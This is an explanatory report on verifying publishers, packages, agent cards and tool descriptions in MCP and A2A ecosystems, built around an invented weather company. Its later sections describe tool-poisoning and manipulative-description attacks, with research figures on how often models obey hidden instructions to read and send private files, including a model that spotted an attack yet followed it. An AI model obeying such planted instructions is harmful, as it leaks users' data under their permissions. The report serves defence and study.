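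They have a different complaint, that the hints don't help an agent recover when a job goes wrong. In their example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight turns out to be non-refundable. No hint covers whether a later call can undo an action. A booking is arguably additive, so even an accurate destructive hint might not have warned the agent.

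Declarations about retries have a similar gap. Many payment services avoid charging twice if the caller repeats a request with the same reference number. `idempotentHint` can declare that a repeat is safe, but it can't specify which parameter holds the reference number, so a client would have to work that out from the tool's schema or description.

The standard reply to such proposals is that labels don't enforce anything. A server can declare itself read-only and delete files anyway, and no label will stop a model from following instructions hidden in a calendar event. The Model Context Protocol project holds that if safety depends on a claim being true, the protection should come from login permissions, network controls or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits the damage a program can do).

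Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, raised a more practical objection to an early draft of SEP-1984. Hefner couldn't see what a client would do differently with the new hints. This objection seems harder to answer, because so few hosts act on the existing hints. Publishers who want to experiment can already put their own labels in a tool's `_meta` section, but ordinary clients won't look for them there.

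Still, a label can be useful if the host enforces rules based on it. A company could label its own tools by the kind of data they read, and its host could use those labels to block outgoing messages once a tool has read customer records during a conversation. With a stranger's server, the host would have to assume the tools are unsafe and rely on the sandbox.

### What A2A has instead

A2A has no equivalent of the four hints. No standard field in an agent card indicates whether a skill only gives advice or also spends money.

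A publisher could add such information through an extension. The Agent Payments Protocol uses one to advertise that an agent can handle payments, and *Anumati* (2026) proposes another that links to the agent's usage policy.

An agent's behaviour is also harder to label than a tool's, because the agent decides what to do after reading the request. If the Event Weather Adviser could book tents as well as recommend them, the same skill might give one customer advice and place a £400 order for another. A fixed label would therefore have to mark every question as a possible purchase.

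The adviser could instead pause the task and ask for approval before placing the order, but a client that is itself an agent might approve the order without asking anyone. It would be safer to list tent booking as a separate skill with its own login requirement. Harbour Weather's server could then refuse any order from a client that lacked permission to book.

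## Who checks that a publisher, package or address is genuine?

Anyone can publish a server or an agent under the title "Harbour Weather", so customers need a way to tell the company from an impostor. Several checks help, but each proves something narrow, such as control of a domain or a package.

### How a publisher earns a name in the MCP Registry

A publisher has to log in before publishing to the official registry, and the login method determines the namespace, according to Model Context Protocol.

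A GitHub login earns a namespace based on the account. A developer with the account `harbourdev` can publish under `io.github.harbourdev/`. To publish under an organisation's name, such as `io.github.harbourweather/`, the developer must be an Owner of that organisation on GitHub. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organisation's servers. (The registry's interactive login currently can't confirm Owners at all, because its GitHub tokens can't read organisation memberships. Organisations have to publish through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, or with a personal access token.)

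To use a namespace based on its domain, Harbour Weather creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, either in a DNS record for harbourweather.example (DNS is the internet's directory of domain names) or in a file at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`. At login, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, Harbour Weather can publish under `example.harbourweather/`. The registry doesn't follow redirects when it fetches the file, so the file must be on the domain itself.

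Both methods prove that a publisher controls an account or domain at login, but not the publisher's legal identity. Someone could open a GitHub account called `harbour-weather-official` and pass the check. If Harbour Weather let its domain lapse, the next owner could presumably publish a new key and release new versions under the old server name.

Leaked credentials are another risk, because anyone holding an organisation's registry token can publish and overwrite any server in its namespace, according to Model Context Protocol. The registry checks a login against every valid key in the domain's records, so a former employee with an old private key could still log in until the company removed the matching record.

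### Does the package belong to the server that lists it?

A namespace alone wouldn't stop a stranger from listing Harbour Weather's npm package as their own. The registry therefore requires most packages to point back to the server name. Harbour Weather has to add one line to the package's own description file:

```json
{
  "name": "@harbourweather/forecast-mcp",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "mcpName": "example.harbourweather/forecast"
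}
```

If a stranger lists this package under `io.github.bestforecasts/weather`, the names don't match and the check fails. The location of the name depends on the type of package, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*:

| Package type | Where the server name must appear |
|---|---|
| npm | `mcpName` in `package.json` |
| PyPI and NuGet | A line in the README, which may be in a hidden comment |
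| Docker-style image | A label on the image |
| MCPB bundle | No such requirement, but the download address must contain "mcp" |

When the names match, the registry has evidence that the publisher controls the namespace and that someone who can edit the package agreed to the link. This doesn't prove that the code is original or safe. If a stranger copied Harbour Weather's code into a new package, added code that secretly uploads data, and put their own server name in the new `package.json`, the package would pass every ownership check.

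MCPB bundles have weaker protection. The registry doesn't validate the file's hash, so it accepts a listing with a wrong hash, and installation fails later when the client checks it. The bundle also doesn't have to point back to a server name, so a stranger could list Harbour Weather's real bundle with the correct hash. Users would then get genuine software from a listing that the company doesn't control.

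### Nobody checks the remote address

For hosted servers, the registry has no equivalent check that the publisher controls the remote address, whichever login method the publisher used, as Model Context Protocol acknowledges.

Suppose the owner of the GitHub account `bestforecasts` publishes this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.bestforecasts/weather",
  "title": "Harbour Weather",
  "description": "Official forecasts from Harbour Weather",
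  "version": "1.0.0",
  "remotes": [
    {
      "type": "streamable-http",
      "url": "https://mcp.harbourweather.example/mcp"
    }
  ]
}
```

The namespace is valid, and there is no package to check. A customer who installs this server connects to the real Harbour Weather and gets real forecasts. `bestforecasts` doesn't see the customer's questions or key, because they go straight to Harbour Weather's domain. But `bestforecasts` controls the description and login instructions, and can change the address later.

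The reverse case, in which `bestforecasts` keeps the title but lists its own address, is more dangerous. Its server could forward every request to Harbour Weather and return the genuine answer, so customers would get the right forecasts while `bestforecasts` collected their keys.

Harbour Weather can't prevent either listing by publishing first, because listings under different server names may give the same address. Under Model Context Protocol, marketplaces are therefore supposed to identify a server by its name and version and not merge listings that share an address. A marketplace that merged them could show Harbour Weather's customers a stranger's login instructions.

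A client can get some of the missing evidence by comparing the name with the address:

| Registry name | Remote address | What a client can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `example.harbourweather/forecast` | On harbourweather.example | Whoever controls the domain published the name, and the address is on that domain |
| `example.harbourweather/forecast` | On a cloud company's domain | Harbour Weather listed the address, but the name doesn't show who runs the server |
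| `io.github.bestforecasts/weather` | On harbourweather.example | The address is Harbour Weather's, but the company may not know about the listing |
| `io.github.bestforecasts/weather` | On bestforecasts.example | Only the title connects the server to Harbour Weather |

Model Context Protocol recommends a domain login for publishers who own their remote server's domain, so that users can see that the publisher's namespace matches the server's address. Requiring a match would exclude many honest publishers, because a GitHub namespace isn't based on the publisher's own domain, and some companies, including GitHub, use a different domain for their server.

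A client could check the listing against the Server Card, although the registry doesn't describe such a check. The card next to Harbour Weather's server has the name `example.harbourweather/forecast`, so a client that fetched it would find a different name in the listing from `bestforecasts`. This would work much like `mcpName` in an npm package. The check wouldn't detect the forwarding server, because `bestforecasts` could publish a matching card on its own domain.

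*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a stricter check, in which a signed statement (an attestation) would list the addresses a server may run from. A host would reject a server that had no signature, had a signature from someone the host didn't trust, or ran from an address not on the list. If `bestforecasts` copied Harbour Weather's attestation, the host would reject it because its address wouldn't be on the list. Each host would still have to decide which signers to trust.

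### Titles, icons, descriptions and repository links

Model Context Protocol describes the registry's role as verifying namespaces and hosting metadata. It describes no check that a title or icon belongs to the publisher, or that a description is accurate, although these are the fields people are most likely to notice. `bestforecasts` could therefore use Harbour Weather's name and logo until somebody complained and a maintainer removed the listing.

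The repository link has a similar weakness. `bestforecasts` could link to Harbour Weather's public source code even if its own server ran different code. A GitHub login doesn't prevent this, because the login needs no access to repositories and the registry never reads the publisher's code.

A cautious buyer should look at the full registry name before the title. Marketplaces can make this harder by displaying only the title.

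### How an agent card is signed

A2A has no official registry to verify names, but a publisher can sign the agent card itself. The signature depends on the exact text, and two programs may write the same JSON with different spacing or a different order of fields. The A2A Project therefore requires a standard form, which it bases on the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. Here is part of Harbour Weather's card before conversion:

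```json
{
  "name": "Event Weather Adviser",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "capabilities": {
    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extensions": []
  }
}
```

And here it is in standard form:

```json
{"capabilities":{"pushNotifications":true},"name":"Event Weather Adviser","version":"2.1.0"}
```

The conversion sorts the fields alphabetically and removes unnecessary spaces. It also drops the empty `extensions` list, because an optional list is empty by default. It keeps required fields even if they are empty, and keeps optional settings such as `"streaming": false` if the publisher included them. A catalogue that deleted that setting to tidy the card would break the signature, even though the card would mean the same thing.

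Harbour Weather then signs the card as follows:

1. It leaves out the `signatures` field, which can't cover itself, and converts the rest of the card to standard form.
2. It writes a short header that identifies the signing algorithm and the key.
3. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a dot, and signs the result with its private key.
4. It adds the encoded header and the signature to `signatures`.

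The decoded header might look like this:

```json
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "typ": "JOSE",
  "kid": "adviser-key-1",
  "jku": "https://harbourweather.example/jwks.json"
}
```

`kid` is the key's ID, and the optional `jku` is the address of a file with the company's public keys. To verify the card, the client gets the public key, repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the result. The check fails if anyone has changed the adviser's address or a word in its skills. A card may have several signatures, so Harbour Weather can introduce a new key before it stops using the old one.

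### Where does the client get the key?

The client can get the key to verify the signature from the card's `jku` address or from a store of keys it already trusts. What the signature proves depends heavily on which source the client uses.

Suppose an impostor copies the adviser's card, keeping "Harbour Weather" in the `provider` field but changing the agent's address. They sign the new card with their own key and set `jku` to their own website. A client that accepts any `jku` will download the impostor's key and find that the signature is valid, but this shows only that the owner of that key signed the card.

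The A2A Project's specification describes signatures as evidence that a card comes from the claimed provider. That holds only if the client can connect the key to the provider, for example because it expects Harbour Weather's keys to be on harbourweather.example. Ghumare similarly treats trust in the organisation behind the key as a separate decision.

Even when checked with the right key, the signature shows only that the card came from Harbour Weather, not that its claims are true. A card that falsely promised forecasts thirty days ahead could still have a valid signature. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues therefore treat proving a card's origin and judging its contents as separate safeguards.

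### What does a signature add to HTTPS?

A client that fetches a card over HTTPS from harbourweather.example has good evidence that the card came from that domain and that nobody altered it on the way, even though the card is unsigned.

Signing a file may add nothing if the public key is on the same domain as the file. An intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the key too, then sign the new file. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* makes this argument about AI Catalog files, and it applies equally to agent cards. The site used to sign its own catalogue this way, but it stopped because the signature gave no protection against such an intruder.

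A signature is more useful when the card reaches the client by another route, such as a private registry, or when the client got the key separately. The table assumes that the client requires a signature in the second and third cases. In the second, it also assumes that the client accepts only keys from harbourweather.example.

| Problem | Unsigned card from harbourweather.example | Signature, with the key on that domain | Signature, with a key the client already trusts |
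|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the card on its way to the client | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A catalogue alters its copy | Avoided, because the client fetches the original | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder takes over the website | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the private key is elsewhere |
| Harbour Weather exaggerates a skill | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The key could also be stored in DNS. *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism* (Serra, 2026) proposes an optional signature for a file that describes an MCP server, with the public key in a DNS record. An intruder who controlled only the web server couldn't change that record, but one who also had the password for the company's DNS service could. Clients would also need protection against forged DNS replies. The proposal was an individual draft due to expire on 25 September 2026.

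### Signing is optional, and so is checking

Under the A2A specification, publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the specification as accessed in November, calls this assurance "a baseline rather than a guarantee" because it exists only where publishers choose to sign.

Because signatures are optional, a malicious catalogue could change the adviser's address and delete the whole `signatures` field, and the card would still conform to A2A. To catch this, a client has to know that Harbour Weather signs its cards, or reject every unsigned card.

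*feat* (sokoliva, 2025) added functions for checking card signatures to A2A's official Python library on 12 December 2025. Developers have to create a verifier, tell it where to find keys, and run it on each card. The verifier then raises an error if a signature is bad or missing, so an attacker can't avoid the check by deleting the signature. The JavaScript library has similar functions, which developers must also set up themselves. Ghumare covers signing in only these two of the six official libraries, and recommends that developers start with verification on the client, because the URL in an unverified card was chosen by a stranger.

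The AG2 framework also leaves signing and verification off by default, and a developer can turn on either without the other. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, an attacker could, for example, change an unsigned card to send calls to another host or remove a login requirement.

Some clients can't check an agent card's signature. Google's trimmed card leaves out the `signatures` field, and adding it back wouldn't help, because the original signature also covers the parts that Google removed. The client would have to fetch the full card to check the signature.

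### How many live cards are signed?

The only available count of signatures covers only 18 public agent cards, which Pico checked on 9 May 2026 for *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*. One card belonged to AgentLair, the company behind the audit. None of the other 17 had a signature, and none of their publishers offered a file of public keys.

This is weak evidence about A2A as a whole. AgentLair sells trust services for agents, so it benefits from poor results, as Pico states. The sample came from one registry and a web search, and left out some cards in an older format because they crashed the tool. Pico also advises publishers to put the signature in `card_signature`, whereas A2A's field is `signatures`. If the tool looked only for `card_signature`, it could have missed a properly signed card. The absence of public key files suggests that few cards were signed, although a publisher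 can give its keys to clients privately.

Larger surveys don't settle the question. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many of their 310 cards were signed. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 cards among 22,341 hosts, but mainly examined whether clients could read them.

Scanners do little to push publishers to sign their cards. Lumar's *A2A agent card* passes unsigned cards and flags only malformed signatures and keys copied from the examples in published standards. The private halves of those keys are public, so anyone could use them to sign a false card.

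### Trust manifests cover both kinds of description

MCP's registry checks and A2A's card signatures work separately. AI Catalog, whose entries can point to either kind of service, has an optional trust manifest that works for both. A publisher adds it to the catalogue entry and leaves the Server Card or agent card unchanged. Harbour Weather's might look like this under ARD's rules:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:harbourweather.example:event-adviser",
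  "displayName": "Event Weather Adviser",
  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "https://harbourweather.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
  "trustManifest": {
    "identity": "did:web:harbourweather.example",
    "signature": "..."
  }
}
```

The `identity` value specifies where the client can find the public key. A `did:web` identity leads to a document on the named website, so it has the same weakness as a key next to an agent card. AI Catalog also supports web addresses, DNS records and SPIFFE, a system that issues identities to software inside organisations.

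The manifest can include attestations, such as a link to a security audit and a hash of the report, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the auditor.

ARD connects the identity to the entry's name. The domain after `urn:air:` identifies the publisher, as *ARD URN Identifier* explains, and the identity's domain has to line up with it, according to *ARD Trust Manifest*. Suppose `bestforecasts` publishes an entry under Harbour Weather's name in its own catalogue:

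- If it uses its own identity, the domains don't match and verification fails.
- If it uses Harbour Weather's identity, it can't produce a new signature without the company's private key.
- If it leaves out the trust manifest, the client has nothing to verify, and the entry is still valid because the manifest is optional.

`bestforecasts` would do better to copy Harbour Weather's genuine manifest and change only the entry's `url`. The signature would still be valid because it covers the manifest but not the rest of the entry. specification.website gives this as another reason to leave its own catalogue unsigned.

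An AI Catalog manifest can include a hash of the document at `url`, and a client that checks the hash would reject a substituted agent card. If Harbour Weather included the hash, it would have to sign a new manifest whenever it edited the card. The hash covers the card and the addresses in it, but not what the running agent does.

The two specifications also seem to conflict on the basic identity check. AI Catalog requires `identity` to match the entry's `identifier`, and has clients reject the manifest if it doesn't. ARD requires only that the domains match. In the example above, the domains match but the full values differ, so a client that applied AI Catalog's rule literally would reject Harbour Weather's genuine manifest.

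## What happens when a description misleads on purpose or changes after approval?

Developers use a tool's description as documentation, but the host also puts it into the model's prompt, next to the user's request. A language model can't reliably distinguish a description of a tool from an instruction, and it can't check either against the tool's code.

A false sentence in a tool definition could lead a model to open a file or send an email using the user's permissions. An unchecked description is therefore a security problem, whether the publisher exaggerates to get the tool called more often, hides instructions in the text, or changes it after people have approved it.

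Agent cards carry a similar risk, since altered cards have misdirected orchestrators too. But the experiments below used tools, so their percentages may not apply to cards.

### Exaggerating to win calls

Ordinary sales language already gets a tool more calls. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a dishonest publisher could take this. For eight kinds of server and five models, one altered server competed with five ordinary ones that did the same job, so an equal split would have given it 16.7% of requests.

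When a tool's description bluntly claimed superiority, the models chose that tool for every request in almost every setting. Putting the claim in the tool's name also usually worked, though less reliably on GPT-4o. With subtler advertising, GPT-4o chose the tool for 22% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 92%, and the other three models for between 63% and 79%. Each combination had only ten requests, and the researchers assumed the 16.7% baseline rather than measuring it.

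*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) changed tools' names and descriptions but not their schemas. Across six models and ten tasks, with five tools per task, the altered tool's average share of selections rose from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model. These figures are for the best of several attempts, so a typical edit would raise the share less.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, counts this as an attack because it can draw calls away from safer tools. Publishers who charge per call can also profit from it. *MPMA* estimates the possible gain at roughly $250,000 a year for web search servers alone, but that figure depends on guesses about how many users pay.

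As a defence, a host can first have a model rewrite every description in neutral language. In Sneh and colleagues' tests, this cut the altered tools' share to between 27% and 63%. Rewriting worked better against a fixed piece of sales text, cutting the share to between 20% and 38%. When the altered text was tuned to stay effective after rewriting, the share was 34% to 68%. The researchers also tried to filter out unnatural wording, but the altered descriptions read as naturally as the honest ones.

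The five models that reviewed descriptions for *MPMA* also missed most of the manipulative ones. They flagged as suspicious 37.5% of the bluntly manipulative descriptions, at most 5% of those with the most polished advertising, and 10% of the honest originals. A marketplace that relied on these models would reject honest descriptions at a higher rate than the most polished manipulative ones.

Exaggerating a server's description may stop helping if everyone does it. In one test, six of eight time servers had exaggerated descriptions, and three of the five models always chose a server with a plain description.

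### Hidden instructions

A description can also contain instructions that have nothing to do with the tool's job. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. For example, a weather tool's description might include an instruction to read a private file and pass on its contents. The model may follow this instruction without calling the weather tool, because the description is in the prompt as soon as the host loads it.

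*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model settings on 1,348 cases built around 353 real tools from 45 servers. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in a poisoned description. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to mislead, which the researchers attribute to their better instruction-following.

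Some newer models are much harder to mislead. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 scenarios on 18 models, through eleven agent-building frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface. Most of the scenarios altered the description, and the rest used other routes, such as the schema or a tool's reply. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied enormously by model:

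| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten cases, and in four of them it identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

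These percentages measure how often models obeyed, and data escaped less often than that. The test secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in only 12% of the successful attempts. In about half of the successful attempts, the model called a dummy tool that recorded the request and sent nothing.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools that web pages offer to agents, also found large differences between models. In one test that relied on the wording of a description, GPT-5.4 called the malicious tool 78% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 38%. In another, the figures were 35% and 0%.

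### How common are hidden instructions?

Crude hidden instructions seem to be rare in public servers. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and scanned tool descriptions from four of them. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for known patterns of hidden instructions and found none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories and a pattern search misses disguised instructions.

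### Can review and scanning catch them?

The official registry can't review tool descriptions from its own records, because `server.json` doesn't contain any. To see them, a marketplace would have to read the source code or connect to each server. When Li and Gao examined public registries in 2025, they found no effective security review.

Automatic scanning catches some attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner from commonly recommended checks. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but also 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. At that rate, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms on the 98,291 tools that Trofimov and Novikov collected, and someone would have to review each one.

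None of the frameworks in the July tests inspected descriptions for instructions. Attacks succeeded less often against Pydantic AI than against most of the others (16.6%), but only because it does not load two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the scenarios. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

That leaves the user to review the text, if the host shows it. Of the four hosts Li and Gao tested, Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop hid the details of tool calls by default, and Cline did not. If a poisoned description led the model to change an email's recipient, the user in those three hosts would see only that an email had gone out. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs before the call, which would give the user a chance to notice the wrong address.

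Showing every description in full is less practical, because nobody would read them all for an assistant with hundreds of tools. A host could more reasonably show the full text when someone installs a server, then only the changes after that.

### Servers change often

Approval applies to the description as it read when it was approved. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version in the official registry. The description, packages or addresses had changed for about half of these servers, and the description had changed for 36.4%.

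The 36.4% is far more than the 8.6% that Bharti found over 89 days, but it covers only servers with more than one version. The share of all 21,643 servers is 15%, and Kraishan's data cover almost a year. Both studies looked at the registry's short descriptions. The registry keeps no history of tool definitions, so it can't show how often those change.

Kraishan also found 370 servers whose remote address had changed to a different host while the registry name stayed the same. Most of these changes were probably routine, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and clients that had already installed the server would get no warning.

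Someone other than the original publisher may make the change. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register, and another 304 that pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. Whoever claimed one of those names could put different software behind a listing that people already trusted.

Honest updates can also go beyond what a user agreed to. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` parameter, which lets the model choose the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, so an ordinary compatibility check would find nothing wrong. But a user who had allowed certain commands had one interpreter in mind, and the same command can do something different in another interpreter.

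### One added sentence triggers a new approval

A host can detect such changes by storing a fingerprint, or hash, of each tool definition that the user approves. Suppose Harbour Weather introduces street-level forecasts and adds one sentence to the description of `get_forecast`:

| | Approved on Monday | Received on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead | Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead. Give the full street address if you know it. |
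| Input schema | `location` is text, `days` is 1 to 7 | The same |
| Fingerprint | `91c4…e07a` | `3fb8…52d1` |

(The fingerprints are invented and shortened. With SHA-256, a common method, a real one has 64 characters.)

1. On Monday, the host puts the whole definition into a standard form, as a publisher does before signing an agent card. It computes the fingerprint and stores it with the text and the server's identity.
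2. On Thursday, the host fetches the tool list again and computes a new fingerprint, which doesn't match.
3. The host keeps the new definition out of the model's prompt. Blocking calls to the tool wouldn't be enough, because a hidden instruction can work without one.
4. The host shows the user the added sentence and asks whether to accept it.

The user may well want a street-level forecast, but the new sentence could lead the model to send their home address to Harbour Weather, which until now received only the name of a city. A host that compared only the schemas would miss this change, since `location` accepts any text.

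The fingerprint doesn't show whether a change is harmful or whether the first version was honest. It also misses changes outside the definition, such as Harbour Weather's unannounced switch to five-day forecasts. The user would get a prompt only when the company later corrected its description.

Card signatures don't replace fingerprints for A2A agents. Harbour Weather can change its agent card and sign the new one, and the signature will be valid. To check whether the card has changed since the user approved it, a client has to keep its own record of the approved card.

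### How many prompts would this cause?

Ameur and colleagues applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 MCP packages and counted how often each rule would prompt the user to approve an existing tool again.

| When the host asks again | New approvals |
|---|---|
| Anything in the input schema, description or title changes | 2,004 |
| Anything in the input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new schema may allow something the old one didn't | 645 |

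The last rule comes from the researchers. It would have caught the `shell` parameter with about a third of the prompts, but it doesn't cover descriptions, so it would miss both the street address sentence and any hidden instruction. Covering descriptions and titles as well as schemas adds 807 approvals, which is probably worthwhile for a stranger's server because some models readily follow instructions in that text.

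Popular third-party servers would have required 1,895 approvals over 228 updates, or about eight per update, compared with 109 over 337 updates for the official reference servers. A host could combine the approvals for each update into one prompt, but users might then read each change less carefully.

### Which hosts ask again?

No major host is confirmed to request new approval when a tool's schema widens. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and security scanners, four of which they ran themselves, and neither saw any of them do this nor found documentation that any does.

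- Microsoft's VS Code keeps the old approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.
- The researchers couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do.
- Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, can flag any change, but a developer has to turn the check on.
- The scanner mcp-scan stored fingerprints of descriptions only, so it would miss a new parameter if the description stayed the same.

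In 2025, Li and Gao found that Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline all loaded updated definitions without validating them. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared one tool list with the next.

A host that asks the user before every call offers some protection, because the user might notice a street address in the request. But the prompt is about the call, so the user may never learn that the description changed.

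Users who run a server from a package on their own computer can avoid unexpected changes by installing an exact version. If they configure `npx` to use the `latest` tag, it can fetch new code each time the server starts. A hosted server can change at any time, and users cannot prevent it.

### Limits outside the model

Scanners miss attacks and some models obey them, so a host also needs limits that hold when the model makes a bad decision. The AG2 framework happened to provide such a limit in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, where only 4.6% of attack attempts through it succeeded and none reached the attacker's server. The models still issued harmful calls, but those calls rarely finished because of how AG2 runs tools. The researchers warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, because it wasn't designed to block attacks.

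A host could set such limits deliberately, for example by blocking its file tool from folders that hold passwords or by allowing outgoing requests only to approved addresses. Isolating only the weather server wouldn't be enough, because a hidden instruction can work through the host's other tools.

Ameur and colleagues built a small program that sits between the client and a server, hides changed tools from the model until the user approves them, and refuses calls that don't fit the approved schema. The program added about half a millisecond per call. In tests with a scripted agent instead of a live model, its strictest setting stopped every attack that was visible in the schema. The program couldn't stop a server that changed its behaviour but kept the same definition. The best protection against that is to give the server little to misuse. For example, if Harbour Weather only receives the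 name of a city, it can't leak anyone's home address.
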